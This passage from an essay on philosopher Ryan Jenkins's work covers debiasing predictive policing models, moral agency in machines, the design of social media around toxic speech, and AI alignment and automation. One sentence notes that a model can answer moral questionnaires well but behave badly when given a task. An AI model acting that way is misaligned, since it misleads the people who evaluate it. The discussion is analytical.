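Jenkins evidently didn't think the matter was settled. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, lists the effect of these systems on public trust as a topic for future research. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used data from a large urban jurisdiction and found that police presence directed by an algorithm reduced serious property and violent crime, though Einarsson and colleagues note that she also found disproportionate racial effects on arrests. A loss of trust would have to be large to outweigh that reduction in crime. So the backfire objection describes a real risk, probably greatest where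 relations with the police are already bad, but nobody has shown that these systems usually backfire.

Lost trust could also make the forecasts less accurate. Many systems learn partly from calls to the police, and people who distrust the police may call less often. The software would then underestimate crime in their neighborhoods. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied unequal reporting in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Earlier research on bias had mostly neglected the problem and focused on feedback loops.

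### Removing features correlated with race

A feedback loop can occur when software learns from arrests. If police look for drugs mainly in Black neighborhoods, they make most of their drug arrests there. The software then sends them back, they make more arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the forecast. Using victims' reports instead of arrests reduces this problem, but other inputs can also track race. Liquor stores and pawn shops, for example, may attract crime and be concentrated in minority neighborhoods.

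Einarsson and colleagues designed their technique to deal with such inputs, whatever their source. They tested it on ResourceRouter, a patrol system sold by the company SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter). ResourceRouter divides a city into squares 250 meters on a side and estimates the risk of crime in each square during each police shift. It uses about 150 features, including past crime, weather, distance to the nearest bus stop and median rent. The technique works as follows:

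1. Train the model on all the features and record each one's *gain*, a measure of how much it contributes to the model's predictions.
2. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the racial or ethnic makeup of the area.
3. Make a first cut, mainly of features whose correlation is above 0.5, and retrain.
4. Give each remaining feature a score that combines its gain and its correlation, and remove those that score above a chosen limit.
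5. Retrain the model and score the features again, since removing some features tends to raise the gain of others.
6. Stop when no feature is over the limit, when accuracy has fallen by more than 10%, or after five rounds.

The authors describe the third step inconsistently. In one passage it removes features with low gain, and in another it removes features with gain above 0.1.

For a feature with gain *g* and correlation *c*, the score in the fourth step is

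(log(2 + 10*gc* + 20*gc*³) − 0.69) / 2

The score is close to zero when either a feature's gain or its correlation with race is close to zero. A feature with a gain of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.6 scores about 0.21, so the strictest limit used, 0.05, would remove it, but the loosest, 0.3, would keep it. If its gain were only 0.01, it would score about 0.03 and both limits would keep it. The technique therefore allows a feature that correlates with race if it has little influence on the forecast.

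The authors tried this on models from four anonymous police agencies in different regions, for crimes ranging from larceny to gunfire. They ran separate tests for the Black, Hispanic, white and nonwhite shares of the population and trained models 2,804 times in all. Of the 872 initial models, 322 went on to the repeated removals and 114 reached the fifth round.

They measured accuracy on six months of data that the models hadn't seen. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen square and shift with a crime above one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are average scores before any removal and after five rounds, under the strictest limit:

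| Agency and crime | Group tested | AUC before | AUC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, gunfire | Black | 0.8277 | 0.8274 |
| C, violent crime | Black | 0.8690 | 0.8698 |
| D, burglary | Hispanic | 0.8420 | 0.8357 |
| D, motor vehicle theft | Hispanic | 0.8656 | 0.8712 |

The differences were tiny and went in both directions. Individual runs varied more. One run of Agency A's robbery model fell to 0.8611 after three rounds, from an average starting score of 0.9071, then recovered to 0.9079 after a fourth. Overall, the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy. The features that most often exceeded the 0.5 correlation threshold were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income.

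The technique's effect on bias is less clear, which is its main problem as a remedy. The study measured which features the technique removed, not whether patrols went to different places. The authors think accuracy held up because the features were redundant, so when household income is removed, other features supply much of the same information. If so, the model may keep sending officers to the same neighborhoods. The authors raise this worry and suggest that calls to the police might be one such substitute, though they believe that removing many features over several rounds reduces the risk.

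An earlier study makes the worry more pressing. In 2018 Mohler and colleagues forced a forecasting system to match patrols to each group's share of the population, which changed where police would go and made the system less accurate. Jenkins and his co-authors lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because they found a better method or because they changed patrols much less.

They also doubt that developers should always remove a feature that correlates with race. Many cities are segregated and crime is often concentrated in a few small areas, so even the best evidence about crime may point disproportionately to one group's neighborhoods. They argue that using such evidence wouldn't obviously be discriminatory. This is reasonable if the evidence is good, but that can be hard to know, because trust in the police and past policing both affect crime reports and arrests.

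Two of the five authors, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman, worked for SoundThinking, whose product the study evaluated. Their employment there gave the team access to models in use, which outside researchers rarely get. The authors published their code, but other researchers would have trouble repeating the test on the same cities because the agencies are anonymous. According to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, *Criminal Justice Ethics* published the study on December 8, 2025, almost two years after it first appeared.

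Other critics doubt that bias in the software is the right focus. Purves (2022), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, argued that the attention to racial bias had overshadowed other moral questions, including how the burdens of policing are distributed and whether people consent to them. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, concluded from simulations that debiasing can't remove structural disparities unless policy changes too. The simulated results depended most on how many officers a city deployed.

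Debiasing may not satisfy the public either. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports interviews with 18 community organizations, researchers and public officials in the Chicago area about a crime-prediction algorithm. Some interviewees used evidence of its bias to argue for better patrol policies, while others used it to reject algorithmic policing altogether. Dropping median income from the model is unlikely to make the second group trust the police more, so the backfire objection could also apply to a debiased system.

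### Machine-learning evaluation and space cyberattacks

Jenkins was also the lead author of a paper in *AI and Society* on evaluating how machine learning affects people. Its approach is to judge a system by the goals and values of the field that uses it. The 2023 policing report follows the same method, so it sets out the purposes of policing before discussing data and algorithms. The work came out of a partnership with Northwestern University that the product-safety company UL funded and that later became Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence. The center also funded *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, a report by Jenkins's group at Cal Poly.

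The National Science Foundation funded the group's 2024 report *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, which offers a way to generate new attack scenarios so that such attacks are less surprising. Jenkins's role in these grants varied. Cal Poly names him as principal investigator on the policing award. His biography in the 2023 video lesson *Does Predictive Policing Make Us All Safer?* describes him as "principal investigator or senior personnel" on grants about driverless cars, policing and cyberwar.

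## Moral machines, online speech and advanced AI, 2016 to 2026

### A dilemma about conscious machines

In 2015 Jenkins and his co-authors argued that a machine can't act for the right reasons because it lacks the mental states that doing so requires. This argument leaves open what would follow if a machine did have a mind. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that it will be very difficult to program artificial agents to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not those agents are conscious. These include decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens, which people increasingly leave to machines.

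If the machine isn't conscious, it will probably lack capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on when they make moral decisions. If it is conscious, it may have them, but it may also have moral standing, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. In that case its makers have created someone to obey them, which might be wrong however good its decisions are.

The argument seems to need four premises:

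1. A machine that isn't conscious can't have empathy or similar capacities.
2. Without those capacities, a machine can't make moral decisions reliably.
3. A conscious machine would have moral standing.
4. It is wrong, or at least morally risky, to create a being with moral standing to do our bidding.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Even if people need empathy to decide well, a machine might decide well without it. Transplant systems rank kidney patients partly by formula, and nobody thinks the formula should feel pity. But people with empathy wrote the formula, and someone has to notice when it gives an absurd result. Jenkins and Purves may have had doubts too, since they called worries about machine "understanding" moot in their reply to Sparrow that year.

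The last two premises have a different problem. They suggest that using a conscious machine might be wrong, which doesn't obviously lead to the conclusion that its decisions would be hard to make reliable. One way to connect the two is to say that a being with moral standing should be free to make up its own mind, so its makers, like parents, couldn't guarantee that it would decide as they thought right.

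In a 2017 chapter, Jenkins, Talbot and Purves recommend consequentialist moral reasoning for machines that aren't conscious. Their advice may not apply to a conscious machine, which might be a moral agent.

Semler (2025) cites both the 2015 paper and the 2017 chapter as examples of skepticism about artificial moral agents on the ground that AI systems lack consciousness. She reads the 2015 paper as claiming that moral judgment requires experiences that feel a certain way. This slightly overstates the paper's claim, which presents such experiences as one possible requirement. Other philosophers deny that a moral agent has to be conscious, and hold that it could be enough to act intentionally and autonomously and to respond to moral reasons.

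Today's language models give reason to doubt several of the dilemma's assumptions. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument and many descriptions of what it is like to be hurt. Developers then train them further on how to behave, rather than programming in a moral code line by line. A model can give a grieving person a considerate answer whether or not it feels anything. So philosophers no longer have to rely on speculation to assess the second premise, because they can give a model hard cases and see how it does.

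Testing reliability is still difficult. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no agreed answer to grade a model against. A model can also answer a questionnaire well but behave badly when it has a task to finish.

The assumption that intelligence and consciousness will arrive together is also in doubt. Jenkins and Purves expected worries about robots' missing capacities to give way to worries about their moral standing, to the extent that robots became "robustly artificially intelligent". Language models are now very capable across many subjects, but whether any of them is conscious remains an open question. People may therefore face both halves of the dilemma at once, without knowing which applies.

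### Online speech and design

Jenkins has also taught and written about speech on social media. In the video *Should Online Platforms Prevent the Spread of False Information?*, he asks whether censorship has any role in creating healthy and productive speech online. The video covers the main worries about falsehoods and the arguments companies have given for refusing to censor them.

His lesson on hate speech covers the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a society that tolerates even the intolerant may lose its tolerance. It also covers how hard hate speech is to define, using the example of a Facebook policy, leaked in 2017, on which groups the company would protect. The policy protected white men but not Black children, because it covered race and sex but not age. Removing hate speech from platforms requires a rule of this kind, and a rule that looks neutral can have strange results.

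Both lessons are about whether to take speech down. In April 2025 Jenkins published a paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics* that Cal Poly lists as "Threads and Needles: A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Online Toxicity". Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers using the method identify the people a technology will affect, including those who never use it, find out what they value, and take those values into account throughout the design process. The method suits Jenkins's view that technologies aren't neutral. A site that ranks posts by how many replies they get, for instance, rewards insults, whether or not anyone intended that.

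Other researchers have tested design changes that leave a post up but slow its spread or make its author think again. *The case against efficiency* (2026) calls such obstacles "friction" and reviews the evidence for them. Facebook, for example, gave less prominence to groups that repeatedly posted misinformation. Vincent and colleagues found that engagement per post in those groups fell by 16–31%, but the groups went on sharing low-quality links much as before.

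Prompts are meant to change the habits. Twitter experimented with warning people when a reply they were about to send might be offensive. Researchers also built a phone keyboard that detected toxic messages as people wrote them, and tested it with 575 participants in a simulated messaging app. Every version of the keyboard reduced toxicity. Participants found it annoying to be slowed down, and prompts that appeared as they typed without delaying them worked better.

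But a prompt works best on someone who would regret the message. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) ran design workshops on a keyboard of this kind. They report in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* that a user who wants to abuse others could keep rewording a message until the warning disappeared, and so learn how to avoid detection.

Prompts don't remove the problem of defining toxicity either, because software still has to classify what people write. But a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken removal, because the person can ignore it and still post. That is a good reason to try design changes first, though platforms may still need to remove threats.

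Jenkins applies a similar concern about design to robots in *Are There Hidden Dangers in Robots that Look Like Us?*, a video about "anthropomorphic framing", which means designing or presenting a machine as if it were a person. In its introduction to the series, Wi-Phi gives the example of voice assistants with female voices and asks whether using them reinforces a bias that women are subordinate. The video covers how engineers' unconscious biases might shape such choices and their responsibility to avoid perpetuating injustice.

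### Ethics as good business

Companies also need a reason to make these changes, and Jenkins (2024) offers one in *Why AI Companies Should Care About Ethics*, a webinar for the training provider CITI Program. He describes an "ethics dividend": ethical conduct earns public trust, which is good for profits. He distinguishes doing right for its own sake from doing it for the sake of something else, and the webinar's description presents ethics as both morally right and a basis for lasting business success. According to the webinar, ethicists can help by clarifying confused concepts, redescribing important ones and supplying expertise.

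This is more optimistic than his 2021 "fool's gold" remark about Silicon Valley's ethics. The two claims are compatible but in tension. If the dividend comes from public trust, a company can collect it by merely seeming ethical, as long as nobody finds out. The argument is also weakest when the right decision would cost a company a lot of money, which is when ethics matters most. Jenkins also has a professional interest in the argument, since CITI Program's *Ryan Jenkins, PhD* describes him as a regular consultant to companies, from startups to Fortune 100 firms.

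Jenkins wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and he and Purves proposed standards for police software, so he doesn't rely on companies' self-interest alone. Both positions suggest he would judge rules for AI one application at a time, but they don't show whether he thinks governments should restrict the development of the most advanced models.

### Alignment and the dangers of AI

Jenkins's talks on AI have mostly been about problems that already exist. He spoke at the University of Waterloo about algorithmic bias, transparency and intellectual property, according to Cal Poly's *Professor Jenkins on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. He also contributed to a CITI webinar on homeland security that covers disinformation, deepfakes and other threats from AI. In December 2025, he discussed how to build weapons and driverless cars "without losing what makes us human", according to the description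 of The Internet is Crack's *AI, From War to Wheels* (2025).

Jenkins has also discussed AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and value, on Spencer Case's philosophy podcast. The description of the episode, *AI Dangers (The Dark Side of Technology, Part 3)*, lists the alignment problem among the topics but doesn't give Jenkins's view of how hard alignment is or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

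The 2016 dilemma bears on alignment, because developers try to align a model partly by training it to want to be helpful. If the model has moral standing, this looks a lot like creating an agent to do our bidding, and successful training would make the moral problem worse. Some philosophers worry especially about an AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its makers.

A defender of alignment could reply that nobody wrongs a being by giving it work it enjoys, and that parents shape what their children want too, though good parents don't raise children mainly to be useful to them. Still, people might have much more to fear from a conscious machine that didn't care about human interests at all than from a willing servant. Jenkins and Purves's argument gives a reason to avoid creating conscious machines, but offers less guidance on what to do if someone has already made one.

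### Work and meaning

Jenkins's interest in whether technologies help people live meaningful lives extends to automation. In *What if Robots Did All the Work?*, he asks whether people should welcome the growing role of technology in producing goods and services. He considers why work is valuable and why critics expect automation to do more harm than good. In its introduction, Wi-Phi assumes that automation will eventually replace most human labor, and asks whether to look forward to "a utopia of leisure" or dread "ennui and poverty".

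He returned to the subject in April 2026 on The Internet is Crack. According to the episode's description, he discussed economic upheaval, artistic purpose and the search for meaning in a future where AI surpasses people at "nearly everything humans value". This is the best-documented of his concerns about advanced AI, although the record shows his questions more clearly than his answers.

The economist Tyler Cowen is much less worried. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he expects the stakes of the coming decades to be so high that the problem will be "how do I deal with all the meaning my life will have". He also doubts there will be mass unemployment and thinks many jobs will still require people. He thinks leisure will probably increase, though he is unsure how soon, and for now AI has made him busier.

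He argues partly from comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still employs the assistant, because her time is worth more in the operating room. Similarly, people could have work even if AI were better at everything, so long as AI was scarce enough to be worth saving for other tasks. But this doesn't guarantee good wages. If running another copy of an AI costs less than a person's lunch, an employer has little reason to pay the person a living wage, and poverty was one of Wi-Phi's two concerns.

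Cowen's experience is also a poor guide to everyone else's. AI makes a famous economist's time more valuable, but it may make a translator's time less valuable if clients have switched to software. People can also live through dramatic events without having anything worthwhile to do in them.

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern's Kellogg School, has a different reason for optimism. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that these can protect well-paid, meaningful work. He does worry about mediocre AI, though not superintelligence. For example, a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker could take the job without making society much richer. Jones's argument is strong for machines like those of the past but weaker for the future Jenkins discussed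 in April, in which machines surpass people at nearly everything and may leave few bottlenecks.

Even then, people might not lose everything that gives their lives meaning. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players for decades, and people still play. Most people who paint or sing have never earned a living from it. Finding meaning could be harder for someone whose purpose depends on being useful, such as a researcher who has spent years looking for a cure that a machine then finds in an afternoon. She should be glad that patients will get the cure, but she would still have to find something else to do.
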